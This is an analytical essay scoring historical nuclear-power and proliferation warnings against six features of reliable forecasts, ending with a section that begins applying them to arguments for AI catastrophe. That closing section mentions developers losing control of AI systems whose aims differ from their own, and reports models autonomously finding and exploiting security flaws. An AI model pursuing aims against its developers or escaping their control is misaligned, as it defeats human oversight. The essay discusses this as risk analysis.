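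Later forecasters made similar mistakes. In 1980, Lovins and his co-writers described dozens of countries as close to building a bomb. Only two or three have built one since, depending on how one dates South Africa's bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) discussed a newer prediction, that neighbouring countries would build bombs if Iran got one and North Korea kept its own. The writer admitted to having sometimes made the same prediction, but described the record of proliferation as "both limited and slow". North Korea has had the bomb for twenty years, and neither South Korea nor Japan has built one.

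### Why so few?

The forecasters mostly counted countries that could build a bomb, but far fewer wanted one. *Forecasting nuclear proliferation (2020)* cites an estimate that in 2003, another 32 countries had enough material to make nuclear weapons. The critics were right that the ability would spread widely, but they wrongly assumed that a large share of these countries would build weapons.

Some countries stopped their weapons programmes partly because they depended on foreign suppliers. Taiwan started its programme before its power reactors, but then came to rely on American uranium for its electricity. At a 1977 meeting about American pressure to stop, most officials said Taiwan had to give in, because reactors would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat from the United States and Canada, and both Taiwan and South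 Korea abandoned their programmes in the late 1970s. Sweden had planned to make bomb plutonium as a by-product of its power programme, but the reactors it could afford needed American fuel, which came with inspections.

As Miller says, these are favourable cases, because all three countries were friendly with the United States and had other reasons to comply. Washington also threatened to withdraw military protection from Taiwan and South Korea. Still, the cases support what promoters of nuclear exports argued at the time. In 1957 the US National Security Council argued that American leadership in civilian technology would help persuade other countries to accept inspections.

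A power programme also attracts attention. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking a bomb. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15 percent of the time if the country had power reactors running or under construction, and 52 percent of the time if it didn't. Their assessments of countries with reactors were not much more accurate overall, because they overestimated nearly half of those weapons programmes. Countries with reactors also faced American sanctions in 29 percent of the years in which they pursued a bomb, compared with 9 percent for the others. An aspiring nuclear state may therefore do better to work in secret without a power programme, as Israel did.

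The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave states a way to promise restraint and inspectors a right to check. The treaty clearly didn't limit the spread of weapons on its own, since Israel, India and Pakistan never signed it, and Iraq and North Korea worked on bombs while they were members. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences lists among the treaty's weaknesses a conflict that Wohlstetter had noticed, between the right to peaceful technology and the prudent use of that right. After India's test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for sales. In 1978 the United States made its own exports conditional on inspection of all of a customer's nuclear sites, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992.

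Alliances probably mattered as much as any of these rules. CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* credits American security commitments with reducing allies' need for bombs of their own, alongside the treaties and the penalties for getting caught. H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) disputes that the treaty alone kept the number of nuclear-armed states in single digits. It points out that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded, for less than noble reasons, to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

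Nobody can say with much confidence how much credit the treaty, the inspections and the export controls each deserve, because they developed together. Montgomery and Sagan's criticisms of statistical studies apply here too. They found that the studies often used poor proxies and overlooked factors such as the desire for prestige and the power of bureaucracies. Miller suggests that fear of proliferation prompted many of the restraints, so the forecasts may have helped prevent what they predicted.

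### Is "vindicated" the right word?

The warning that civilian nuclear technology would help some states get the bomb was correct. Of the six states that have built one since 1963, three relied heavily on civilian technology: India used a research reactor, Pakistan used stolen centrifuge designs, and South Africa used an enrichment plant that it justified by its energy plans. Israel and North Korea owed less to civilian technology, and China got its early help from the Soviet Union for an openly military programme. India's 1974 test disproved the promise that peaceful exports would stay peaceful.

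Lovins's article in Foreign Affairs called nuclear power the main driving force behind proliferation. That can hardly be right, since Israel and North Korea got the bomb without nuclear power, and 28 countries had nuclear power but never sought the bomb. The article also said that the world could not have nuclear power without proliferation. The world has had both so far, but 24 of the 31 countries with working power programmes in 2017 had no nuclear weapons. Lovins could fairly reply that none of this tests his central argument. He was comparing the actual world with one that had no nuclear industry, where Khan would have had no centrifuge designs to copy and Iran would have had no excuse for enriching uranium. Comparing countries can't settle whether he was right, because the industry's technology was available to all of them.

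Wohlstetter's warning has held up best. He described a mechanism that outsiders could watch for, rather than forecasting how many states would get the bomb. Iran followed it closely, except that it used uranium instead of plutonium and also broke the rules by hiding plants. By June 2025, Iran had done nearly all the work of making material for about ten bombs, much of it in plants that inspectors were visiting.

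## Did the warnings change what happened, and at what cost?

Kennedy's forecast of 15 or 20 nuclear powers is hard to score partly because governments acted on it. Many other warnings have the same problem. If people heed a warning and the harm never comes, the warning may have been right and useful, or just wrong.

A clean safety record says little about whether a warning was right if people acted on the warning. Suppose a critic says that a type of reactor has an 80 percent chance of a serious accident within 20 years, or 10 percent if its owners replace a certain valve, while the manufacturer says the chance is 5 percent either way. If the owners leave the valve alone and 20 years pass without a serious accident, that outcome was nearly five times as likely by the manufacturer's estimate (95 percent) as by the critic's (20 percent). If they replace it, the estimates for the same outcome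 are 95 and 90 percent, so the record is hardly evidence for either side.

This prevents good warnings from being scored unfairly, but it also excuses bad ones. A scorer therefore has to check what changed, why, and whether the change could have prevented the harm.

### The radiation limits

Letters quoted by Calabrese show that Gofman and Tamplin helped prompt the National Academy's review of radiation risks. The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, who requested the review, wrote that the two scientists had raised doubts about the existing limits. Cyril Comar, who chaired the Academy's committee, wrote that the leading radiation bodies all disagreed with their analysis, but that public concern had forced the committee to take up the issue.

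Some review would probably have come even without Gofman and Tamplin. The Secretary's letter also cited ten years of new evidence from people and animals. Scientists at the University of Minnesota had been questioning the AEC about a planned plant at Monticello since 1966, before Gofman and Tamplin took an interest in power plants. Gofman and Tamplin probably made the review happen sooner and made sure it dealt with cancer.

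The AEC proposed the tighter emission limits in June 1971, more than a year before the Academy's committee reported, so the committee's review can't have prompted them. The public dispute probably pushed the AEC to act. Under the final version, issued in 1975, designers were to keep a neighbour's dose from a plant's gas releases to about 0.05 millisieverts a year, a hundredth of the old limit for an individual. But even near the Dresden plant in 1966, people in the most exposed direction received an average of only half the new limit. Because doses were already low, the new limits mostly kept releases from rising as the industry grew, and they can't explain why the cancers in the 1969 calculation never appeared.

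### Reforms and opinion after Three Mile Island

After the 1979 accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required instruments that show directly whether a relief valve is open and how close the cooling water is to boiling. It also required better training, a technical adviser on every shift, and emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. Plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and circulate reports of mishaps, such as the one at Davis-Besse that could have warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

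The accident did much more to prompt these reforms than the critics' earlier warnings, which had mostly concerned large pipe breaks. Without the accident, the commissioners might still have acted on Creswell's concerns about Davis-Besse, but they probably would not have required new training and equipment at every plant. Critics can claim more credit for the emergency planning rules, because local groups had criticized Three Mile Island's evacuation plans before the plant opened.

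The accident also changed public opinion. Beforehand, about 60 percent of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and about 30 percent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, each side had about 45 percent. Support recovered somewhat within a few months and then fell again.

The physical harm can't explain this shift, since the accident killed nobody at the time. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks earlier, and the television networks devoted 40 percent of their evening news to the accident in its first week. The company's spokesmen also gave reassurances they had to retract, which fed existing distrust of the industry.

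### Why did construction slow?

The American slowdown began before the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they ordered no more for about three decades.

Weak demand was one reason utilities cancelled nuclear plants. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, enough to double in a decade. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to about 2.5 percent a year, or less than 30 percent a decade. Utilities cancelled many coal plants too. Demand also seems to matter across countries. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) cites a study by Fuhrmann that found more reactor construction in more economically developed countries.

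Other writers mostly blame regulation. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), the research group AI Impacts reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts considers rules that changed during construction especially damaging, but is unsure whether activists had planned this. The Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, argues more confidently in *The Death of Anti-Nuclearism* that the movement of the 1970s "succeeded in massively increasing the cost of nuclear energy" by frightening people about radiation, but this is an opinion piece and doesn't estimate the effect.

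*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) has better evidence that opposition raised costs. It finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. Higher wages in those states should have raised the cost of both kinds of plant. The finding is only a correlation, but interest rates and weak demand don't easily explain it either, because they also affected coal plants.

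Interest rates and delays made each other's effects worse. The table shows how much interest adds to the cost of a plant if the utility spends the same amount in each year of construction and pays interest until the plant opens.

| Construction time | At 6 percent interest | At 12 percent interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% | 27% |
| 12 years | 41% | 101% |

The longer construction time alone adds 28 percentage points, and the higher interest rate alone adds 14. Together they add 88, so more than half of the increase comes from the two acting together.

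Opposition stopped some individual plants. The owners of Shoreham, on Long Island, spent more than 5 billion dollars building their reactor but never ran it commercially, because the county and state governments refused to take part in the evacuation plan. In France, the government announced a huge programme without a parliamentary debate, and protests mostly failed. The country now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. But France also had a state-owned utility that built many copies of a few designs, so politics was not the only difference.

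Chernobyl's effect on reactor construction is also disputed. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) treats the accident as one factor among several. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) finds that growth in the number of operating reactors dropped sharply after 1986, mainly in democracies. But reactors often open a decade or more after a utility orders them, so the American part of that drop mostly reflects decisions from the 1970s.

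Their evidence on who opposed nuclear power after Chernobyl is more convincing. Fossil fuel companies' campaign donations in the United States rose by about 40 percent relative to other firms' in the 1986 election cycle, though the result is only borderline significant. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions each made about one more anti-nuclear speech every eight months, but did not talk significantly more about hospitals, clean air or other health issues. Some of the opposition came from nuclear power's competitors, who had reasons to oppose it whether or not the warnings were true.

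### What people burned instead

How much opposition to nuclear power harmed people's health depends on how many reactors it stopped and what replaced them. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated how many more people would have died if fossil fuels had generated the electricity that nuclear plants produced worldwide from 1971 to 2009. They used rates of 28.7 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. They assumed that coal would have replaced every reactor that ran at more than 65 percent of its capacity and gas the rest, so coal would have supplied about 95 percent of the replacement electricity.

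Kharecha and Hansen concluded that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths, with an uncertainty of about a factor of four either way. If gas had been used instead of all the reactors, their method would give only about 180,000 prevented deaths. Sovacool and others criticised the analysis, and Kharecha and Hansen answered in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013) that they had never assumed nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels. They defended their assumption that coal would have replaced a large share of nuclear power by arguing that coal plants resemble nuclear plants in size, running time and cost. That is reasonable for the 1970s, but less so for places where gas later became cheap.

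The 1.84 million figure estimates the deaths prevented by reactors that ran, but the same death rates can also give a rough idea of how many deaths resulted from stopping others. A large reactor that produces 8 terawatt-hours a year prevents about 230 deaths a year if it replaces coal and about 22 if it replaces gas. It prevents almost none if the alternative is wind power or if nobody needs the electricity. Makarin and colleagues count about 40 American reactors that companies have abandoned during construction since the 1980s. Replacing all 40 with coal plants would cause about 9,000 deaths a year, as many as the World Health Organization projects for Chernobyl in total. Replacing them with gas would cause about 900. Opposition caused only some of these cancellations, and where demand had disappeared, nothing had to replace the reactor.

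*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* names Lovins among the environmental thinkers who preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a "bridge fuel".

Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011, after Fukushima. To estimate what replaced it, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained an algorithm on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict how much electricity each power plant would produce every hour, with and without the closures (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for faster growth in renewable energy. The estimated health cost was 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. An earlier version of the study estimated 1,100 additional deaths a year (Washington Examiner, *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*). The cost would have been much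 lower if Germany had closed its coal plants at the same time and found cleaner electricity elsewhere.

In Japan, the price of the replacement fuel mattered more than its pollution. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines the shutdown of all the country's reactors after Fukushima. Utilities imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by up to 38 percent, with the largest increases mostly in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and very cold weather killed more of them. The study estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities, which have 28 percent of Japan's population.

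Extending that rate to the whole country would give about 4,600 deaths, twice the roughly 2,300 disaster-related deaths that Fukushima Prefecture has recognised. But people in small towns may respond to prices differently from people in large cities. The 2019 paper concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The abstract of the published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), doesn't repeat that conclusion.

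*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found a different cause of death in Japan. After the shutdown, the government asked people to save electricity, and many used less air conditioning during extreme heat. The news site Context puts the estimated toll at 7,710 deaths a year from 2011 to 2015. Neidell and colleagues had found only small effects from hot weather, so the total for Japan remains very uncertain.

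The largest estimate comes from Makarin and colleagues, who say the world lost 318 million years of life because of the slowdown after Chernobyl. They multiplied a shortfall of 0.301 reactors per country per year by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 missing reactors, then multiplied that by about 816,000 years of life per reactor. The estimate of years per reactor comes from satellite measurements of haze, which fell by about a fifth over the nearest city after a plant opened.

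Both numbers look too high. The 389 include 173 missing American reactors, nearly twice as many as the country had in 1985, although utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978. The haze estimate covers whole plants, which often have several reactors, but the calculation applies it to each reactor. It also assumes that the missing reactors would have displaced as much pollution as plants opened after 2000 did. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the result literally.

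They also point out that with few new reactors opening, democracies kept old ones running longer, and older reactors have more accidents.

### Scoring a warning that people heeded

A forecaster who claims to have prevented a harm needs separate evidence for that claim. The evidence must show that someone changed something because of the warning, and that the change came early enough and was large enough to explain why the harm didn't occur. The warning about thermal pollution passes this test, because critics' lawsuits pushed utilities to build cooling towers, which directly addressed the problem. Sternglass can't claim that his warning prevented the infant deaths he described, because he said they had already happened.

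Sometimes a scorer can calculate how much to allow for reforms. The first precursor study, if misread as a forecast, implied about ten American meltdowns between 1985 and 2026. If the reforms removed about 85 percent of the risk, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff expected, the expected number falls to about 1.5, and the chance of no meltdowns rises to more than 20 percent. The reforms could therefore explain most of the gap between ten meltdowns and none.

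If the allowance covers the whole gap, the warning's frequency estimate should go unscored rather than count as correct, though the forecaster can still get credit for identifying a real hazard. If it covers only part of the gap, the rest counts as error.

The same rule applies to the promoters. When they gave their assurances in the early 1970s, they were describing plants that lacked the instruments, training and emergency plans added later, so the good American record since 1979 is only weak evidence that they were right.

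## Which features of a warning went with its being right?

The record is good enough to judge at least part of most of the warnings, even after allowing for what people changed in response. In the table, a hazard counts as real if there is one well-documented case of it. "Untested" means that the record is too short or thin to judge, and a dash means that the warning contained no separate claim of that kind.

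| Warning | Hazard exists | Frequency | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer near working plants | Untested | – | Wrong |
| Infant deaths near Dresden | Wrong | – | Wrong |
| Lung cancer in uranium miners | Right | – | Right |
| More core damage than builders expected | Right | Right | – |
| Emergency cooling fails after a large pipe break | Wrong | Untested | Untested |
| Accidents with mass casualties | Right | Untested | Mixed |
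| Waste leaks from where it is stored or buried | Right | Untested | Untested |
| Theft of material for a bomb | Mixed | Untested | Untested |
| War or sabotage at plants | Right | Untested | Untested |
| Civilian technology helps states get the bomb | Right | Mixed | – |
| 15 or 20 nuclear-armed states by 1975 | Right | Wrong | – |
| Heated water kills fish | Right | Right | Wrong |

Some of these marks are debatable. For example, the mark for mass casualties relies on projected cancer deaths from Chernobyl, so anyone who rejects the linear no-threshold model would lower it.

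The critics were better at identifying hazards than at estimating their frequency or size. Eight of the twelve hazards they warned about were real. Of the nine claims about frequency or size that can be settled from the record, three were right, two were mixed and four were wrong, all because they were too high. The promoters mostly erred in the other direction. They put the rate of core damage too low and the cost of an accident far too low, but they were right about emergency cooling and about radiation doses to people living near plants, and they usually admitted that a serious accident was possible.

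### Six features to test

A feature is useful only if a careful reader could have checked it before the outcome was known. These six pass that test, at least in principle:

1. Experiments or observations had already shown each step from the cause to the harm (an established mechanism).
2. Someone had measured how much of the hazard reached the people at risk, instead of assuming it (measured exposure).
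3. Partial versions of the harm had already happened, often enough to count (precursors).
4. People who stood to lose if the warning was true had accepted the specific point (a concession).
5. The outcome did not depend much on how other people or governments would respond.
6. The figure given for the harm did not require every safeguard to fail at once.

### Mechanism and exposure

Nearly every warning in the table had an established mechanism. Physicists knew that decay heat melts uncooled fuel, that radiation causes cancer and that plutonium from a reactor can go into a bomb. Two warnings lacked such a mechanism, as a reader in 1972 could have noticed, and they were the two that were wrong about whether a hazard existed. Nobody had shown that doses like those around the Dresden plant could kill infants, and the evidence that steam would keep water out of a hot core came from a model nine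 inches long.

But a warning could be right about how a harm would happen and still be wrong about its size. Gofman and Tamplin were roughly right about how much cancer a given dose of radiation causes, but far off about how much nuclear plants would cause, because they assumed the dose people would receive from the plants.

Measured exposure looks like the best guide to how large a harm will be. Researchers had good evidence of what miners were breathing, and their warning held up. Sandia's casualty figures instead assumed a release far larger than the one at Fukushima. Sternglass is a harder case because he used instrument readings, but his highest readings measured the gas in the plume rather than anyone's exposure to it.

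The warnings about fish count against this feature. Anyone with a thermometer could measure the heated water, yet critics still exaggerated its effects. The feature also has no obvious meaning for a warning about weapons. The nearest equivalent may be the number of governments that wanted a bomb. Forecasters tended to count the much larger number that could build one. The equivalent is easy to see now, but probably no one applying the feature in 1963 would have thought of it.

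### Precursors and concessions

Counting precursors, or near misses, helped most with forecasting how often core damage would occur. Two of the closest forecasts, the second precursor study and the industry's reply to the first, started from such counts. Near misses also came before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Browns Ferry.

Precursors can also mislead. Kennedy had four nuclear powers to extrapolate from and still expected far too many new ones. Anyone who extrapolated from the accident rate up to Chernobyl would have made a similar mistake. In 1980 Ramberg had hardly any precursors to point to, yet he was right that war would reach nuclear plants.

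Having precursors to cite is also partly a sign that a warning came late. The warning about miners scores well on every feature, but many miners had already died by the time researchers could count the deaths. Critics who wait for that kind of evidence will rarely be wrong, but their warnings will often come too late to help.

Concessions were informative when they were specific. The best examples are the findings that engineers at Babcock and Wilcox and at TEPCO reported internally. Critics made concessions too, and Tamplin's rejection of Sternglass's fallout estimate should have worried Sternglass's supporters more than anything the AEC wrote.

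A concession can prove less than it seems to. Many of the largest casualty figures came from the AEC and its successor's contractors, and critics reasonably treated this as an admission. But the officials had admitted only that such an accident was possible, and had called it extremely unlikely. Scientists at Oak Ridge correctly conceded that the calculations behind emergency cooling were unproven, but the cooling worked anyway. Outsiders also could not read the most telling concessions, which were in company files.

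### Other people's choices, and safeguards that fail together

Warnings that depended on other people's decisions did badly when they included a number, and Kennedy's is the clearest example. Those that described only a mechanism did better. Wohlstetter's argument depended entirely on what governments would choose to do, but it held up well because it did not predict how many states would get nuclear weapons.

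The physical warnings all had some of this problem too. Dresden's operators chose to release far less gas than they were allowed to, utilities built cooling towers, and the evacuation at Fukushima itself caused harm. This feature is a matter of degree, so it is probably a better guide to how much to trust a number than to whether a hazard is real.

The largest casualty figures were for accidents in which everything went wrong, including the weather. So far, anyone who discounted such figures would have been right about early deaths among the public.

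Judging a warning by how many things had to go wrong would have been misleading for the accidents themselves. At Fukushima and Browns Ferry, a single event disabled several safeguards at once. Anyone who dismissed those sequences because too many things had to fail would have repeated General Electric's mistake of treating failures as independent. A narrower test, whether the things that had to go wrong would need separate causes, works better. For example, one flood can disable several generators, but wind blowing towards a city would have a separate cause.

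### What people usually go by

Credentials did little to distinguish good warnings from bad ones. Sternglass and Kendall were both university physicists, while Ford, who had no technical training, exposed real gaps in the AEC's evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found something similar when he scored thousands of political forecasts by hundreds of experts. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts with more years of experience were no more accurate, nor were those forecasting in their own field, although the experts did far better than a group of undergraduates.

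How a warning reaches the public may matter more than its author's qualifications. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public controversies over technology and health from 1948 to 1971. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, 18 of the 31 warnings were valid. Warnings were more often true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government agency or a citizens' group. They were also more often true when there were no other health scares in the news.

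The nuclear cases fit that pattern only partly. Ordinary epidemiology established the harm to miners, as Mazur would expect. But the Union of Concerned Scientists was a citizens' group, and its general worry about core damage was justified.

Precise numbers make a claim easier to score, but they don't make it more likely to be true. Sternglass's correlations were precise, and so were the accident odds from the 1960s that the AEC's own staff thought useless.

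Sincerity is an even weaker guide to who was right. Gofman and Cohen both seem to have believed what they wrote, yet they contradicted each other. The president of the company that ran Three Mile Island may well have believed his assurance about safety, too.

A financial interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but not to reject it. The industry's estimate of core damage was self-serving, yet it turned out to be one of the closest forecasts. The AEC had reason to understate the radiation dose around Dresden, but its figures have held up. TEPCO is a counterexample, since it had a financial reason to call its own tsunami estimate hypothetical. Other kinds of interest were no better a guide to whether a claim was right. *An “Atomic Garbage Dump” for Kansas* (Walker, 2006) describes how politicians joined scientists in opposing the AEC's waste site in Kansas. Their complaint that the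 agency had not explored vital technical issues was sound, whatever they stood to gain from making it.

Vividness seems to be unrelated to accuracy. Mazur found that warnings hyped by journalists or by their own sources were as likely to be valid as the rest. Tetlock suspects that the relationship is negative among political experts. He writes in The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry* that his results favour the sceptics who think more famous experts are less accurate. He explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that experts who want media attention shouldn't be diffident.

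### How experts and the public judged nuclear risk

The public does respond to vividness, or at least to dread. The best-known evidence is in *Rating the Risks*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues. They asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a service club and a group of risk experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The students and the League put nuclear power first, and the service club put it eighth. The experts judged it much less risky than the other groups did.

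The experts' ratings closely followed the estimated yearly deaths from each activity, while the other groups' ratings followed them only moderately. Slovic's team could predict the students' and the League's ratings almost perfectly from how much people dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end on every quality the team asked about. People saw it as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and catastrophic.

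This doesn't show that the experts were right about nuclear power. Researchers could check the ratings for handguns or air travel against actual deaths, but for nuclear power they had only technical estimates, which Slovic's team admitted were uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood. The experts' ratings of nuclear power therefore mostly matched other experts' estimates, and the core damage rate in the main official study was about four times too low.

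The public's fears were also less exaggerated than they first appear. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than 25 percent expected at least 100,000. Slovic's team contrasted this with the official worst case of 3,300 prompt deaths, but left out the roughly 45,000 later cancer deaths that the same worst case implied. The more reasonable projections for Chernobyl run from 9,000 to 30,000 deaths, though spread over decades. By that standard, a guess a little over 10,000 was good, while 100,000 was several times too high.

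The public's ranking was more clearly wrong about radon. Slovic (2012) reports in *The perception gap* that people consistently rate nuclear power and its waste as high risks and X-rays and radon as much lower ones, while most radiation experts rank them the other way round. Radon is the gas that gave the miners lung cancer, so the public worried least about the hazard with the strongest evidence of harm. Slovic attributes the gap largely to people's trust in whoever manages a technology and to the technology's direct benefits, and does not think differences in knowledge explain it in any simple way.

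Other researchers doubt that experts are generally more accurate. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with lay people and found little evidence that experts were more accurate, partly because the early studies had weak methods. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) found that both groups were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood. Neither public worry nor calm within the profession is good evidence on its own of whether a warning is right.

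### How often are alarms false?

A warning's features should raise or lower a starting estimate of how often warnings prove false. Three reviews give such an estimate, and their estimates differ almost as widely as possible.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms and found that only four were: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. In *The Global Warming Alarm*, an unpublished manuscript, Green (2011) started with 71 suggested parallels to the alarm over climate change, kept 26, and found that none of the forecasts in those 26 had been accurate.

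| Review | Cases | False alarms | Where the cases came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner | 88 | 4 (5%) | Alleged false alarms, from literature and interviews |
| Mazur | 31 | 13 (42%) | An earlier researcher's list of controversies |
| Green | 26 | 26 (100%) | Suggested parallels to climate change |

Most of the difference comes from definitions. Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it and there was later at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. That definition is sensible for studying how often governments regulate something harmless, but it is the wrong test for warnings. For example, the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism does not count as a false alarm, because no government restricted the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner classed 28 cases as real risks, 32 as unresolved and 11 as alarms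 that nobody regulated. If all 11 were false, adding them to the 4 false alarms that met the definition would make 15 of the 43 cases with a clear answer false alarms, or 35 percent, not far from Mazur's figure.

Nuclear power and Three Mile Island are both on the list. Hansen and Tickner reject the view that they were false alarms, arguing that its supporters consider only accidents and radiation near plants and ignore waste and cost. Waste and cost are good reasons to hesitate over a reactor, but they don't make a mistaken warning about cancer correct. Scoring each claim separately avoids this problem.

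Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of Hansen and Tickner's classification for calling risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox objected, among other things, to using the lack of a known safe dose as a criterion. By that standard, cancer near nuclear plants would count as a real risk however small the dose. Hansen and Tickner accept that their categories are partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they stand by their finding that genuine false alarms are rare.

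Green's coding has worse problems. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) checked the two cases he knew well in a related document by Green and Scott Armstrong. Green and Armstrong had marked the forecast about radon in homes as wrong in direction, which would mean that breathing radon saves lives. Hansen and Tickner list the same hazard as a real risk. Because the two reviews give opposite answers about radon, their overall percentages are poor starting estimates.

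Mazur's 42 percent is the most believable of the three figures because he took his cases from a list that someone else had compiled without knowing how they would turn out. But it covers only warnings that became public controversies, and it isn't fully independent of the nuclear record, since his cases included X-rays and the storage of radioactive waste, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004).

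### What would test these features

The six features are hypotheses. Twelve warnings are very few, and they are not independent, because several concern the same reactors, accidents or people. The features also come from someone who already knows how the warnings turned out, which makes a pattern easy to find. A feature that has nothing to do with accuracy and matches each warning's result half the time has a 7 percent chance of matching at least nine of the twelve. If this were true of all eleven features, the six proposed here and five that people commonly rely on, there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one would match nine or more.

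The hypotheses make separate predictions. Warnings that cite an established mechanism should usually be right that the hazard exists. Those based on measured exposure should be more accurate about its size, and those based on counted precursors should be more accurate about its frequency. Concessions should help only when they cover the exact claim. Numerical estimates should be least accurate when they depend on other people's choices or on separate safeguards failing together.

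A fair test would need warnings from many technologies, including ones newspapers ignored, along with the reassurances given in reply. Mazur's 31 cases would be a start. Regulators' files would add warnings that never became public controversies, such as the 133 safety tasks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had listed by early 1979. One group would judge each warning's features from documents written before the outcome, without knowing what happened, and another would score the outcomes.

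If warnings with a certain feature are right 75 percent of the time and those without it are right 50 percent of the time, a study would need about 115 warnings, half of them with the feature, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A good feature to start with would be whether forecasters measured the exposure or assumed it, because the prediction that those who assumed it overestimate the harm more often is easy to refute. If they overestimated it no more often than those who measured the exposure, the pattern in the nuclear cases was probably luck.

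## How do the arguments for AI catastrophe do on the same features?

Nobody has run that test, so the six features are still only a rough guide. But they can help in judging warnings whose outcome is not yet known, such as the warning that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe.

That warning rests on at least three separate arguments. People might use AI for a cyber or biological attack, developers might lose control of systems whose aims differ from their own, or AI might cause an accident in something that depends on it. Most of the recent evidence concerns large AI models, which companies train on huge amounts of text and then improve by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. An agent is a model that can carry out a task on a computer by itself,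 for example by running programs and visiting websites.

"Catastrophe" covers a huge range of harm. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. (OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company's other safety framework may define catastrophic risk differently.) Human extinction would mean about 160 million times as many deaths as that threshold. Evidence that AI will cause serious failures therefore falls far short of showing that it will kill everyone, and the two claims need separate scores.

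### Deliberate misuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts wrote with the backing of some thirty governments, covers misuse at length. In outline, the argument is:

1. AI models can do, or explain, much of the skilled work behind a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
2. Some people want to cause mass harm and mainly lack the skill.
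3. Neither the models' safeguards nor outside defences will stop all of them.
4. Somebody will therefore use AI to cause a catastrophe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a good reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put most of the defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and better-maintained software. They also point out that defenders can use AI. OpenAI partly agrees. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last.

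The mechanism is well established for cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems. With the right tools and access, it can do this without a person guiding each step.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, its main rival. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. The flaws have been there since the methods were created. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

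The discovery is strong evidence that AI can do highly skilled work of this kind, but nobody is known to have misused it. The companies restricted access to the findings and told the US government. Still, two laboratories independently found such weaknesses within months, so others probably can too, and according to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones.

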